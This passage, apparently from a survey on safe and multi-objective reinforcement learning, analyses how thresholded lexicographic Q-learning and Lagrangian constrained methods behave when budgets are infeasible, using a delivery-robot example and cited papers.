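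More recent designs still use a fixed threshold for each objective across all states, as the threshold procedure in Alcaraz's 2026 thesis does. Alcaraz calls this procedure more controversial than plain lexicographic selection because the choice of threshold "may be somewhat arbitrary".

### Costs and rewards already received

A Q-value covers only future rewards, but designers usually mean a threshold to apply to the whole episode. Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues encountered this mismatch in *Empirical evaluation methods for multiobjective reinforcement learning algorithms* (2011), where they compared TLQ with a weighted sum of objectives on three grid worlds. Tercan (2022) reports in *Solving MDPs with Thresholded Lexicographic Ordering Using Reinforcement Learning* that the weighted sum did better when rewards arrived before the end of an episode, because TLQ could not account for rewards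 the agent had already received.

Suppose Leibniz's ass needs 20 units of food in a day and has eaten 15 by noon. In the afternoon it can eat 8 more units and lose three plates to thieves, or eat 6 more and lose none. Either plan brings the total above 20. But TLQ compares only the afternoon amounts with 20. Because both fall short, it maximizes food and chooses the first plan, so the ass loses three plates to get 2 extra units it didn't need.

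With costs, the same omission makes the agent exceed its budget. Suppose the delivery robot has a cost budget of 8 for two parcels and uses route B for the first, at a cost of 4. Route C has a cost of 8, which is within the budget if the robot ignores the cost it has already incurred. It takes C for the second parcel and finishes with a total cost of 12.

The overspending can grow without limit. Suppose a robot has a budget of 1 and passes 100 stops, where it can collect an extra parcel at a cost of 1 each. At every stop, collecting that parcel and no others afterward would add a cost of only 1, which is within the budget, so the robot collects all 100. Li and Czarnecki warn that TLQ's policies can be "arbitrarily bad" even when another policy meets the threshold from every state.

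The standard remedy is to include the running total in the state. The agent adds what it has already received to what it expects to receive, and compares the sum with the threshold. The ass compares 23 and 21 with 20, finds that both plans meet the threshold, and chooses the one without thefts. The robot finds that route C would bring its total to 12, so it takes B again, for a total of exactly 8.

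If later costs count for less, the agent also needs to know how much time has passed. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, add the time step to the state for this reason and say that, to their knowledge, earlier work on multi-objective Q-learning had not identified this need. Suppose an agent with a budget of 5 and a discount factor of 0.9 has a running cost of 3 and considers an action that costs 3 more. After one step, the total would be 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7, over budget, but after five steps it would be 3 + 0.59 × 3, or about 4.8, within budget.

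Tercan and Prabhu use the running total to turn a problem with one threshold into an ordinary problem with a single reward. In their example, a driver crosses the country with a fixed budget for tolls, and the state records the current city and the money left. At the destination, the driver receives a reward for arriving in that city if they stayed within budget, or a penalty proportional to the overspend if they didn't. Standard convergence proofs then apply. The penalty also provides a sensible fallback, because a driver who cannot stay within budget does best by overspending as little as possible.

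The disadvantage is that the agent has more states to learn about. Being in a city with $10 left is now a different state from being there with $30 left, and the agent needs experience of both. Tercan and Prabhu also warn that until the agent learns to stay within the budget, every completed trip ends in a penalty, so it may learn to avoid finishing trips.

### Chance and noisy estimates

A running total is still not enough when the threshold applies to an average over random outcomes. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) examines this with a problem called Space Traders, in which a ship flies from planet A to planet B and back. The whole trip must succeed at least 88% of the time and, subject to that, be as quick as possible. Each leg has three options, and the safer ones take longer.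 The indirect route always succeeds, the direct route succeeds 90% of the time, and teleporting succeeds 85% of the time.

The best policy is to fly direct to B and return by the indirect route, which succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 time units on average. A TLQ agent has trouble finding this policy because, once the ship is at B, it chooses the direct route home, which passes the threshold with a 90% chance of success and is faster than the indirect one. With that return leg, flying direct from A succeeds only 81% of the time overall, so the direct route out appears to miss the threshold. The agent therefore takes the indirect route out and the direct route back, which takes 19.9 time units on average.

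If the indirect route from A were closed, every first move would appear to miss the threshold, and the agent would fall back even though the best policy was still available. The running total makes no difference, because the ship earns its success reward only at the end and so always reaches B with a total of zero. The agent would need to account for the trips that failed before reaching B, but Q-learning chooses actions at B without that information. Ding and colleagues tried redesigned rewards, statistics gathered across episodes, and commitments to a course of action over several steps, but found limitations in these methods too.

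They also stress the effect of small estimation errors. In ordinary Q-learning, an agent that picks the wrong action because of a small error loses little, since the two actions have similar values. With a threshold, a small error can move an action's estimated value across it and change the agent's choice completely.

Vamplew and colleagues measured the effect of estimation error on a version of Deep Sea Treasure with ten possible routes, by adding the same error to every estimate. An agent using a weighted sum made no mistakes, because the ranking of the routes stayed the same. The agent with a threshold made many wrong choices even when the error was minimal, and nearly all its choices were wrong when the error was large. In one case the time limit was 13 and a route took 14. An error of 2.5 made the route appear to take 11.5, and it rose from eighth place to first. These errors made routes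 look better than they were, which leads an agent to treat a threshold as met when it isn't. An error of the same size in the other direction would make a route that takes 12 appear to take 14.5, and the agent would reject it although it meets the limit.

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues had already reported this interaction between noise and thresholds in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021). Their agents had a main task and a second objective of disturbing their surroundings as little as possible, as when a mobile robot avoids knocking things over. During learning, agents with a threshold on impact sometimes stopped taking useful actions when the risk of crossing it seemed too high. We would expect a false fallback to have this effect, because an agent usually disturbs its surroundings least by doing nothing.

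### Judging the whole policy instead of each action

Tercan and Prabhu's Lexicographic Projection Algorithm avoids several of these faults by comparing the threshold with the total reward from a whole episode, including rewards received along the way. In the maze, an agent that takes the detour earns the full goal reward and an agent that bumps into the wall forever earns nothing, so one threshold can separate them.

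To protect the first objective while improving the second, the algorithm calculates each objective's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters improves that objective fastest. It then adjusts the second objective's direction so that its angle to the first objective's gradient is at most 90° − Δ. An angle of 90° would be enough if steps were infinitely small, but a real step in that direction can lower the first objective. A larger Δ protects the first objective more but leaves less freedom to improve the second.

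This protection can make the agent more cautious than the threshold requires. In the two-function test described earlier, where F₁ had a threshold of −0.5, the algorithm finished with F₁ at −0.450 and F₂ at −0.580. When Tercan and Prabhu let it give up some of F₁'s surplus, it finished with F₁ at −0.496 and F₂ at −0.554. However, its path was less steady, because it repeatedly lowered F₁ too much and then had to raise it again.

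They then trained neural-network policies on two mazes, running each experiment with 10 random seeds. They counted a seed as successful if its final policy succeeded in 90 of 100 episodes.

| Maze | First objective | Second objective | Successful seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs along the path | Avoid bad tiles | Save time | 7 of 10 |
| Reward only at the goal | Reach the goal | Avoid bad tiles | 4 of 10 |

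These results improve on TLQ, which fails in both kinds of problem, but six of the ten seeds still failed on the second maze. In one successful run on that maze, the agent temporarily reached the goal less often as it began to avoid bad tiles. Tercan and Prabhu attribute this dip to policies that do nothing, which the agent later abandoned.

The algorithm's guarantee does not cover these experiments because it applies to smooth, concave objectives, which have a single peak, and the return of a neural-network policy generally isn't concave. Noise also remains a problem because the training program compares the threshold with the total from one episode at a time. An unlucky episode can send the agent back to improving an objective that its policy already satisfies on average.

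In a larger problem, the agent had to find the right fruit among the 32 leaves of a branching tree, where each fruit had six nutritional values. The algorithm succeeded with a suitable Δ but failed with Δ = 0, and TLQ also failed.

Learning safety first may also make an agent overcautious even when it makes no error about the threshold. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) first trained a simulated vehicle to reach its target safely with high probability, then adjusted that policy to balance safety and cost. The vehicle still took conservative routes, and the paper suggests this may be because the adjustment started from the safest policy.

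## Why Lagrange multipliers grow without bound

Constrained learners have no fallback for when every policy exceeds the safety threshold. In that case, the Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily safety violations are penalized, rises until training stops. The delivery robot then ends up on route A, as it did under the lexicographic ordering, but only if the multiplier can grow large enough. Programmers often cap it because a very large multiplier can ruin the training of a neural network.

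### How a price enforces a budget

The standard method combines reward and cost into one score, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost, and it cannot be negative. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the best policy maximizes J(π) − λC(π). Finding it is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each step's reward is r − λc.

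To see why a price can enforce a budget, hold the policy fixed and look for the λ that makes L smallest. For a policy within budget, the smallest value is J(π), at λ = 0. For a policy over budget there is no smallest value, because raising λ always lowers L further. The policy whose smallest value is highest is therefore the solution to the constrained problem. The dual problem takes these steps in the opposite order. It finds the best score at each price,

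g(λ) = max L(π, λ) over all policies π

and then looks for the price with the lowest g(λ).

A primal-dual method works on the policy and the price together. It improves the policy at the current price, measures the policy's cost, and then updates the price with a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this rule with a separate multiplier for each limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the same kind of update as standard for training language models on human feedback under constraints.

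With multiplier λ, the robot's routes score 2 − 3λ for A, 6 − 4λ for B and 10 − 8λ for C, leaving out the shared term λd. C scores highest when λ is below 1, B when it is between 1 and 4, and A when it is above 4. Suppose the budget is 5, the step size is 0.1, and the robot recomputes the best route after every update. It starts at λ = 0 on route C, which is 3 over budget, so λ rises by 0.3 per update and reaches 1.2 after four updates. The robot then switches to B, which is 1 under budget, and λ falls by 0.1 per update until C is best again. From then on it takes C once in every four updates, which gives the 25% mixture that earns 7, the same value as g(1).

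### The price at an infeasible budget

Now suppose every policy exceeds the budget by at least a fixed shortfall. Each update then adds at least η times the shortfall to λ, so λ never decreases. The dual problem also has no solution. For the robot with a budget of 1, g(λ) = 2 − 2λ once λ is above 4, and this keeps falling as λ rises.

| Updates so far | Price λ | Best route | Cost above budget | Next change in λ |
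|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | C | 7 | +0.7 |
| 2 | 1.4 | B | 3 | +0.3 |
| 11 | 4.1 | A | 2 | +0.2 |
| 1,000 | 201.9 | A | 2 | +0.2 |

The robot's route stops changing after 11 updates and matches the lexicographic fallback, but the multiplier keeps rising by 0.2 per update. Dividing 0.2 by the step size gives the shortfall, 2.

Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2021), in *Infeasibility detection with primal-dual hybrid gradient for large-scale linear programming*, found the same pattern in a related algorithm. When a linear program is infeasible but its dual is feasible, the solution variables converge while the dual variables, which are the Lagrange multipliers, diverge at a steady rate. The direction in which they diverge can be used to prove that the program is infeasible.

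The multiplier's growth rate equals the shortfall times the step size only if the program takes plain gradient steps. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) updates its multiplier with Adam, which rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient. The first step then depends only on whether the agent is over or under budget. If the shortfall stays constant, the multiplier grows at about the same rate whether the shortfall is 2 or 0.2.

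A constrained agent takes longer to match the lexicographic one when the last small reduction in cost means giving up more reward. It prefers route A to another route once λ exceeds the other route's extra reward divided by its extra cost, which is 4/1 = 4 for B. For the fourth route described earlier, with a cost of 3.01 and a reward of 9, the ratio is 7/0.01 = 700. With that route available, the robot would keep taking it for about 3,500 updates before switching to A, whereas a TLQ agent with accurate values takes A at once. Many designers would prefer the fourth route, but the constrained robot ends up with it only if training happens to stop before the switch.

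The step size also affects how fast the multiplier grows. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) used a multiplier step size of 5 × 10⁻⁷ in its robotics experiments. At that size, a million updates would raise the delivery robot's multiplier to only about 2.1, and the robot would still take route B. Convergence proofs usually require step sizes that shrink over time but have an infinite sum, so the multiplier still diverges, but more slowly. If the k-th step size is 0.1/k, the robot needs about 47,000 updates to switch to route A instead of 11.

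The multiplier grows slowly when the budget is only slightly infeasible, even with a constant step size. At a budget of 3.1, the robot's multiplier settles near 4. At 2.9, it passes 4 and then rises by 0.01 per update, reaching only 13.8 after 1,000 updates. A designer could easily think it was about to settle.

Most theory excludes infeasible budgets by assuming Slater's condition. If some policy π₀ is under budget by a margin m, its score at the optimal price λ* is J(π₀) + λ*m. Under strong duality, that score cannot exceed the best feasible return J*, so

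λ* ≤ (J* − J(π₀)) / m

For the robot with a budget of 5, route B has a margin of 1, so the bound is (7 − 6)/1 = 1, which is the value λ oscillated around. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a bound to restrict the multipliers to a finite range without changing the answer. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), on teams of agents, and *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), on language models that write database queries, assume that a strictly feasible policy exists and call the assumption standard. No such policy exists at an infeasible budget, so neither paper's guarantees apply there.

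### Slow recovery after the budget changes

Suppose the designer notices after 1,000 updates that the budget of 1 was a mistake and raises it to 5. Route A is now 2 under budget, so the multiplier falls by 0.2 per update. It has to fall from 201.9 to below 4 before the robot takes another route, which takes 990 updates. Until then, the robot earns 2 per trip, although it could earn 7.

Recovery takes even longer if the budget is corrected by a smaller amount. With a new budget of 3.5, route A is only 0.5 under budget, and the robot needs almost 4,000 updates to leave that route. In general, the recovery time is roughly the number of updates spent at the infeasible budget, times the old shortfall, divided by the new margin.

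Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the usual multiplier update is a form of integral control, which responds to the accumulated total of past errors. Control engineers call the slow recovery windup. Stooke and colleagues add terms that respond to the current excess and to how fast it is changing, which reduces the oscillation and overshoot of ordinary multiplier updates. But their method keeps the accumulated term, so an infeasible budget would still drive that term upward unless the program limited it.

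Augmented Lagrangian methods can make windup much worse. They add a second penalty for exceeding the limit and also use that penalty's weight as the multiplier's step size. *CSPO* (2026) explains that these methods increase the weight whenever the violation fails to shrink, which can make the multiplier grow rapidly. At an infeasible budget, the violation stops shrinking once the agent reaches its minimum cost. If the weight started at 0.1 and doubled after every update, ten updates on route A would raise the robot's multiplier by about 205, more than the plain method raised it in 1,000 updates.

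The simplest remedy is to reset λ whenever the budget changes. A robot that restarts from λ = 0 with a budget of 5 takes route C for its first four updates, at a cost of 8 per trip. That may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a real site.

### What a diverging price does to a neural network

Comparing three known routes is as easy when λ is 200 as when it is 4, but a neural network has to learn from gradients, and the cost part of the policy's gradient grows in proportion to λ.

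Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with an agent that had to reach a goal in a video game arena. For the first 7.5 million steps, they required it never to touch the ground, which was impossible. They replaced that constraint with a feasible one for the last 2.5 million steps. The multiplier grew without bound, and the policy updates grew with it. The error of the critic (the network that estimates values) diverged, and the agent's performance collapsed.

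Their solution was to normalize the multipliers. Each constraint k has a parameter z_k, which cannot be negative, and a softmax function turns these parameters into weights:

λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

where a₀ is a constant. The reward receives whatever weight remains, λ₀ = 1 − (λ₁ + … + λ_K), so all the weights together add up to 1. In the same experiment, the normalized multipliers and the critic's error stayed bounded. Roy and colleagues designed the method for feasible constraints that take an agent a long time to learn to satisfy, since these also drive an ordinary multiplier very high.

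A large multiplier can also cause trouble by giving errors in the cost estimates more influence on the policy. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a baseline whose policy minimized the multiplier λ times a network's estimate of future cost. True costs lay between 0 and 100, but nothing kept the estimates from going negative. They fell to about −800, and the agent's return collapsed. Setting a floor of zero on the estimates fixed the problem. The cost limit in these experiments was 25, so this failure does not require an infeasible limit.

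A large multiplier does not always produce a safe policy either. Tessler and colleagues trained simulated robots with several fixed multipliers on motor torque. A walking robot used 13.6% torque on average with a multiplier of 0.1 and 17.8% with a multiplier of 100. A humanoid used 28.6% with a multiplier of zero and 30.5% with a multiplier of 100, but only 24.3% with their adaptive method. With exact optimization, a larger multiplier could never increase torque use. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a large penalty early in training can make an agent ignore the reward and get stuck in a poor local solution. An agent whose multiplier diverges may therefore end up with a cost well above the achievable minimum.

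### How a cap changes the fallback

Many implementations cap the multiplier, λ. Tessler and colleagues' reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO) keeps λ between 0 and a maximum, λ_max. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps its multiplier between a minimum and a maximum, and *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* caps its baseline's multiplier at 100.

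At an infeasible budget, the price rises to the cap and stays there. The agent then maximizes reward minus λ_max times cost, so the cap determines its fallback:

| Cap on λ | Route at a budget of 1 | Cost | Reward | Updates before the robot changes route if the budget rises to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | C | 8 | 10 | It never does |
| 2 | B | 4 | 6 | About 10 |
| 10 | A | 3 | 2 | About 30 |
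| None | A | 3 | 2 | 990, after 1,000 updates at the old budget |

With a cap of 2 on the multiplier, the robot stays on route B for good, although A is safer. A cap of 10 gives the same fallback as no cap and a much faster recovery. But to choose it, the designer must know that the robot needs a multiplier above 4 to switch to A. That minimum depends on the rewards and costs of routes the robot may not have learned yet.

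If the multiplier's cap is too low, the agent can also exceed a feasible budget. With a budget of 3.5, the robot should split its trips between A and B, which requires a multiplier of 4. A cap of 2 keeps it on B, where its cost of 4 exceeds the budget.

Tessler and colleagues' proof that RCPO finds a feasible policy assumes that every local minimum of the cost is feasible, so an agent that keeps reducing its cost will always end up within the limit. At the end of their last appendix, they write that if this assumption is false, the constraint acts only as a regularizing term, with its strength capped at λ_max.

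Designers sometimes choose the cap based on reward rather than safety. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a series of fixed multipliers and sets the cap at the largest one before the average return falls to 75% or less of its level without a penalty. The resulting caps ranged from 1 to 30 across environments. In training, the average multiplier peaked at less than half the cap, so the cap probably had little effect at those budgets. For the delivery robot, the same rule would reject every multiplier above 1, because B earns only 60% of C's reward. With a cap below 1 and a budget of 1, the robot would always take C, which has the highest cost of the three routes.

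A fixed penalty weight acts like a multiplier that starts at its cap. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which trains language models to be helpful without being harmful, avoids tuning a multiplier by penalizing only cost above the limit, at a fixed weight. With a weight of 2 and a budget of 5, the robot's best policy is the 25% mixture, since each unit over the budget adds a penalty of 2 and gains only 1. With a budget of 1, its best route is B. No accumulated multiplier has to come back down when the budget changes, but the designer has to choose the weight, which also determines the fallback.

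Some normalization formulas can also act as a cap. The robot's choice depends on the weight on cost divided by the weight on reward. With one constraint, the softmax formula makes this ratio exp(z₁ − a₀), which has no upper limit, so the robot can still come to choose route A. That route is best once the weight on cost is above 0.8 and the weight on reward is below 0.2.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming* (Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues, 2022) also makes the weights add up to 1, but limits the constraints to half of the total, so the ratio of constraint weight to reward weight never exceeds 1. At a ratio of exactly 1, routes B and C tie and A scores lower, so the delivery robot would never choose A. Corsi and colleagues wanted to protect performance, because ordinary multipliers can rise so fast early in training that the agent neglects its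 task. Their wheeled robot reached its target in about 95% of episodes, against 87% without constraints, and almost stopped making the wasteful turns that the constraints penalized.

Roy and colleagues trained an agent with five feasible constraints at once. It learned to satisfy all five but failed at its main task because the constraints left the reward very little weight. They then added a constraint requiring the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes, and used that constraint's multiplier to increase the weight on the reward. With this change, the agent learned to complete the task while satisfying the original constraints. If one of the safety limits were impossible to meet, its multiplier would compete with the multiplier for reaching the goal, and the agent might no longer fall back to minimizing cost.

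### Caps in language-model agents

The same choice arises when developers train language models to work within a budget of tokens or steps. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained agents on tasks such as coding requests that take several turns. The agents received a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. One method, Rate, learned a penalty for each budget, subtracted it from the reward whenever an agent exceeded that budget, and raised it if the agent did so too often.

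Lamb and colleagues capped the multiplier at 1, so a success that goes over budget never scores less than a failure within budget. Without the cap, the multiplier could rise above 1, and an agent that could complete its task only by overspending would then score better by stopping early and failing. The option to stop early usually keeps the spending limit feasible, but using it this way defeats the purpose of the agent.

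Another of their methods, Gate-Neg, always gives −1 for overspending, so it does favor failing within budget. It generally produced the highest compliance, but its rate of success within budget averaged 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget. A method that only withheld the reward for overspending was 3.3 points below. The Rate method was 7.5 points below, while a method that combined a learned price with a penalty for the size of the overspend was only 2.9 points below. Most of these comparisons use a single training run per method. Lamb and colleagues also state that capped prices do not guarantee the target rate of overspending, so a strict budget still requires a hard cutoff.

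### Setting the limit at a level already reached

The policy-based algorithm in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, PB-LRL, uses multipliers but avoids infeasible budgets because the designer doesn't set the budget. It first trains the policy to be as safe as it can and records the safety value k that the policy attains. It then maximizes reward while requiring a safety value of at least k − δ, for a small tolerance δ. The policy that attained k meets this requirement with a margin of δ, so Slater's condition holds and a finite multiplier is enough.

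The delivery robot first learns to take route A, which has a safety value of −3. A tolerance of 0.5 then sets the minimum acceptable safety value at −3.5. The Lagrange multiplier settles around 4, and the robot divides its trips equally between A and B. The tolerance shrinks during training, so the robot gradually returns to taking A every time.

In practice, PB-LRL runs its stages at the same time but at different speeds. It trains for safety fastest, adjusts the multiplier more slowly, and trains for reward slowest. While the safety value is still changing, the program keeps resetting k to the latest estimate, so the policy always appears to meet the limit and nothing pushes the multiplier up.

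The algorithm still depends on a good estimate of k. Suppose a lucky batch of trips gives route A an estimated cost of 2.8, and the algorithm stops updating k at that point. With a tolerance of 0.1, the limit becomes 2.9, which is infeasible, so the multiplier still grows without bound.

A more serious weakness is that an agent that learns safety badly sets itself a lax limit. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* compares its algorithms with RCPO and others on three tasks. On a grid with unsafe squares, the two versions of PB-LRL were about as safe as RCPO and earned far more reward. On a busy road intersection, every algorithm had about as many collisions as a random agent, but one version of PB-LRL still learned to earn a high reward. The paper describes this as failing gracefully, but it also means that the agent pursued reward without having learned to drive safely.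 With a fixed budget, the penalty for collisions would have kept rising, although RCPO, which had such a budget, was no safer in this test.

### Two limits that cannot be met

If one budget is infeasible and its multiplier has no cap, the multiplier eventually pushes the agent toward the lowest cost. When two budgets are infeasible, there may be no policy that minimizes both costs, and the multipliers' step sizes then determine which budget the agent exceeds by more.

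Suppose the robot has two kinds of cost, each with a budget of 0, and three policies that earn the same reward:

| Policy | First cost | Second cost |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 5 |
| Q | 2 | 2 |
| R | 5 | 1 |

No policy meets either limit. A lexicographic agent that ranks the first limit higher picks P, which has the lowest first cost. A constrained agent minimizes λ₁ times the first cost plus λ₂ times the second. It picks P when λ₁ is more than three times λ₂, R when λ₂ is more than three times λ₁, and Q in between.

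If both multipliers use the same step size, Q raises them equally. They stay equal, and the agent stays on Q while both grow without bound.

Now suppose the first multiplier's step size is ten times the second's. While the agent uses Q, λ₁ grows ten times as fast as λ₂, so the ratio between them climbs past 3 and the agent switches to P. On P, the first cost is 1 and the second is 5, so λ₁ grows only twice as fast as λ₂. The ratio falls back below 3, and the agent returns to Q. It keeps switching in such a way that the ratio stays near 3. If p is the share of updates on P, the average costs are 2 − p and 2 + 3p, so

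10(2 − p) = 3(2 + 3p)

which gives p = 14/19. The agent uses P about 74% of the time and Q about 26%. By the same calculation, it uses only Q if the first step size is at most 3 times the second, and only P if it is at least 15 times the second.

A general rule lies behind these numbers. Each multiplier grows in proportion to its step size times the average excess, and the agent minimizes the costs weighted by those multipliers. The mixture it settles on is the one that minimizes

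η₁ × (first excess)² + η₂ × (second excess)²

The units also matter, because the excesses are squared. If the designer records the first cost in centimeters instead of millimeters, the numbers become ten times smaller, which has the same effect as dividing the step size by 100. The agent in the last example would then have an effective ratio of 0.1 instead of 10, and would mostly use R instead of P.

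Adam changes the result again because it makes each multiplier grow by roughly its own step size per update, however far the agent exceeds the limit. If the step size for the first limit is ten times that for the second, λ₁ becomes about ten times λ₂, and the agent uses only P. A programmer who switches optimizers to make training smoother may therefore also change which limit the agent breaks.

Neural networks add further complications. *LOCU* (2026) notes that when a method combines several costs into one number, the constraint gradients can cancel and stall learning, or reinforce each other and make the multipliers oscillate. It also notes that some multi-constraint methods do not explicitly address how to bring a policy back within the limits after it has left them.

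Some methods for language models now use thousands of constraints at once. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) fine-tune a model with a separate constraint and multiplier for every training example. In their safety task, the probability of refusal must be above one threshold for each harmful request and below another for each harmless one. Mislabeled data can make these constraints contradict each other. Suppose the same request appears once as harmful, with a refusal probability of at least 0.9 required, and once as harmless, with at most 0.1 allowed. With plain updates and equal step sizes, both multipliers grow without bound and the model settles on refusing half the time. If the request is labeled harmful three times and harmless once, the model refuses 70% of the time. Hounie and colleagues let the training program loosen individual constraints for a penalty, so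 that a few overly strict ones do not dominate the rest.

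## Switching to cost reduction and relaxing the budget

Constrained learners can work without a Lagrange multiplier that accumulates over time. Some methods check at each update whether the agent is over budget and, if it is, train it only to reduce cost. When the budget is infeasible, these methods usually leave the delivery robot on route A. Other methods relax the budget and subtract a penalty for the relaxation from the reward. Depending on the penalty, they can leave the robot on any of its routes.

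### Recovery steps

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, changes the policy a little at a time. Each update has to stay within a trust region, a limit on how far the agent's action probabilities may move at once. CPO looks for the change x in the policy's parameters that solves

maximize g·x subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ ε

where g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, and c is the current excess over the budget, C(π) − d. The matrix H translates a change in parameters into a change in behavior, and ε is the size of the trust region. CPO works out new multipliers for every update, so an infeasible budget cannot wind them up.

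One update can reduce the cost by at most √(2ε bᵀH⁻¹b), according to this approximation. If the excess c is larger than that, no update within the trust region meets the budget. CPO then ignores reward and takes the step that reduces cost the most:

x = −√(2ε / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b

Achiam and colleagues added this recovery step because approximation errors sometimes push the policy over budget. They intended it for an infeasible update, which is different from an infeasible problem. When only the update is infeasible, several recovery steps in a row can still bring the agent within budget.

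Suppose the delivery robot mixes its routes and can shift 10 percentage points of its trips at each update. It starts on route C with a budget of 5. The best single update lowers its cost only from 8 to 7.5, which is still over budget, so CPO takes recovery steps that move trips from C to A. After six of these steps, the robot takes A 60% of the time and C 40%, for a cost of 5 and a reward of 5.2. CPO then resumes maximizing reward, and about eight updates later the robot reaches the best mixture of B and C, which earns a reward of 7.

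With a budget of 1, the first six updates are the same. After ten updates, the robot always takes route A. That route's cost of 3 is still over budget, so CPO stays in recovery for the rest of training and reward never influences the robot again. CPO therefore reaches the safety-first fallback without using a penalty multiplier.

In CPO's pseudocode, each proposed step is shortened until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraints. No step can pass that test during recovery, so the program has to accept steps that lower the cost without satisfying the constraints, or the policy will never move. The recovery formula also proposes a step of the same size however small the cost gradient is. Near the minimum achievable cost, the estimated gradient may be mostly sampling noise, and only the check on each step keeps the policy from changing at random.

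A recovery step can also limit the loss of reward. The method in *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (Xuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) checks whether the agent can return to the budget without losing reward. If it can, the method reduces cost as far as possible while preserving reward. If it can't, the method chooses the way back that loses the least reward. Both cases assume that some policy meets the budget, so the method does not cover a budget that no policy can meet.

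### Alternating between reward and cost

Xu, Lang and Lan (2021), in *CRPO*, use a simpler rule that needs no special calculation for infeasible updates. Constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO) repeats these steps:

1. Estimate the policy's cost under each limit.
2. If every estimate is within its budget plus a small allowance, save the policy and take one step to increase reward.
3. Otherwise, pick any limit that the policy exceeds and take one step to reduce that cost.

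When training ends, the program returns one of the saved policies at random.

The experiments used an allowance of 0.5, which can hide a budget that is slightly too low. A robot with a budget of 2.6 would accept costs up to 3.1, so route A would qualify. With a budget of 1, no route qualifies and the robot never reaches step 2. It reduces its cost until training stops, and the program has no saved policy to return. If the programmer returns the latest policy instead, the robot takes route A.

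CRPO keeps no record of past violations, so if the designer corrects the budget from 1 to 5 after 1,000 updates, the next update increases reward. The uncapped multiplier took 990 updates to recover from the same mistake.

For problems with finitely many states and actions, Xu and colleagues prove that the lost reward and the excess cost both shrink in proportion to 1/√T after T updates. They measure lost reward against the best policy within the budget, so the theorem does not apply when no policy meets the budget. With neural-network policies, they prove the same rate for excess cost, up to an error that shrinks as the network gets wider. The earlier primal-dual result they compare it with has a much slower rate of 1/T^¼.

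The experiments with CRPO used two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm, with two cost limits in each. CRPO's costs fell below the limits sooner than those of a primal-dual method with a tuned step size, and it earned more reward. The limits were feasible in both problems, so the results show how well CRPO returns to a budget, but not how it behaves when no policy can meet the limits.

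### Choosing among several violated limits

Achiam and colleagues give their recovery formula for a single limit. CRPO handles several limits, and Xu and colleagues let the program choose any violated one to act on; their guarantee holds whichever it picks. When the limits cannot all be met together, this choice determines the agent's fallback.

The robot in the earlier example has two costs, each with a budget of 0, and three equally rewarding policies: P has costs of 1 and 5, Q has 2 and 2, and R has 5 and 1. If the program always picks the first exceeded budget on its list, it reduces only the first cost and the robot ends up on P. A programmer who writes a simple loop over the budgets may therefore create a strict order of priority by accident. If the program picks an exceeded budget at random, both costs have equal influence and the robot ends up on Q, which has the lowest total cost.

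Always picking the limit with the largest excess also leads to Q, but this result depends on the units. If the designer records the first cost in units ten times smaller, P, Q and R have first costs of 10, 20 and 50. The first limit then always has the largest excess, and the robot ends up on P.

The opposite rule, which Tercan and Prabhu attribute to Uchibe and Doya's *Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards*, ignores the most violated limits when limits conflict. This can make those violations worse. Suppose the robot takes Q 90% of the time and R 10%, so its costs are 2.3 and 1.9. No change lowers both, so the robot ignores the first cost and reduces the second by taking R more often. That raises the first cost further, so the robot keeps ignoring it and ends up always taking R, with a first cost of 5. If it had started with 10% P instead of 10% R, it would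 have ended up always taking P. The rule may make sense if a very large violation means that a limit can't be met, but here the outcome depends only on where the robot started.

### Cutting cost without abandoning reward

Recovery steps can leave an agent safe but useless. *SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2026) studies this problem with a cost budget of 0, where any violation counts as a failure. Costs cannot be negative, so no policy can go below this budget, and on a hard task the budget may be infeasible. The paper argues that CPO's recovery steps drive the agent toward extremely cautious policies. Once the agent reaches zero cost, returning to a useful policy may require a temporary violation, which CPO forbids.

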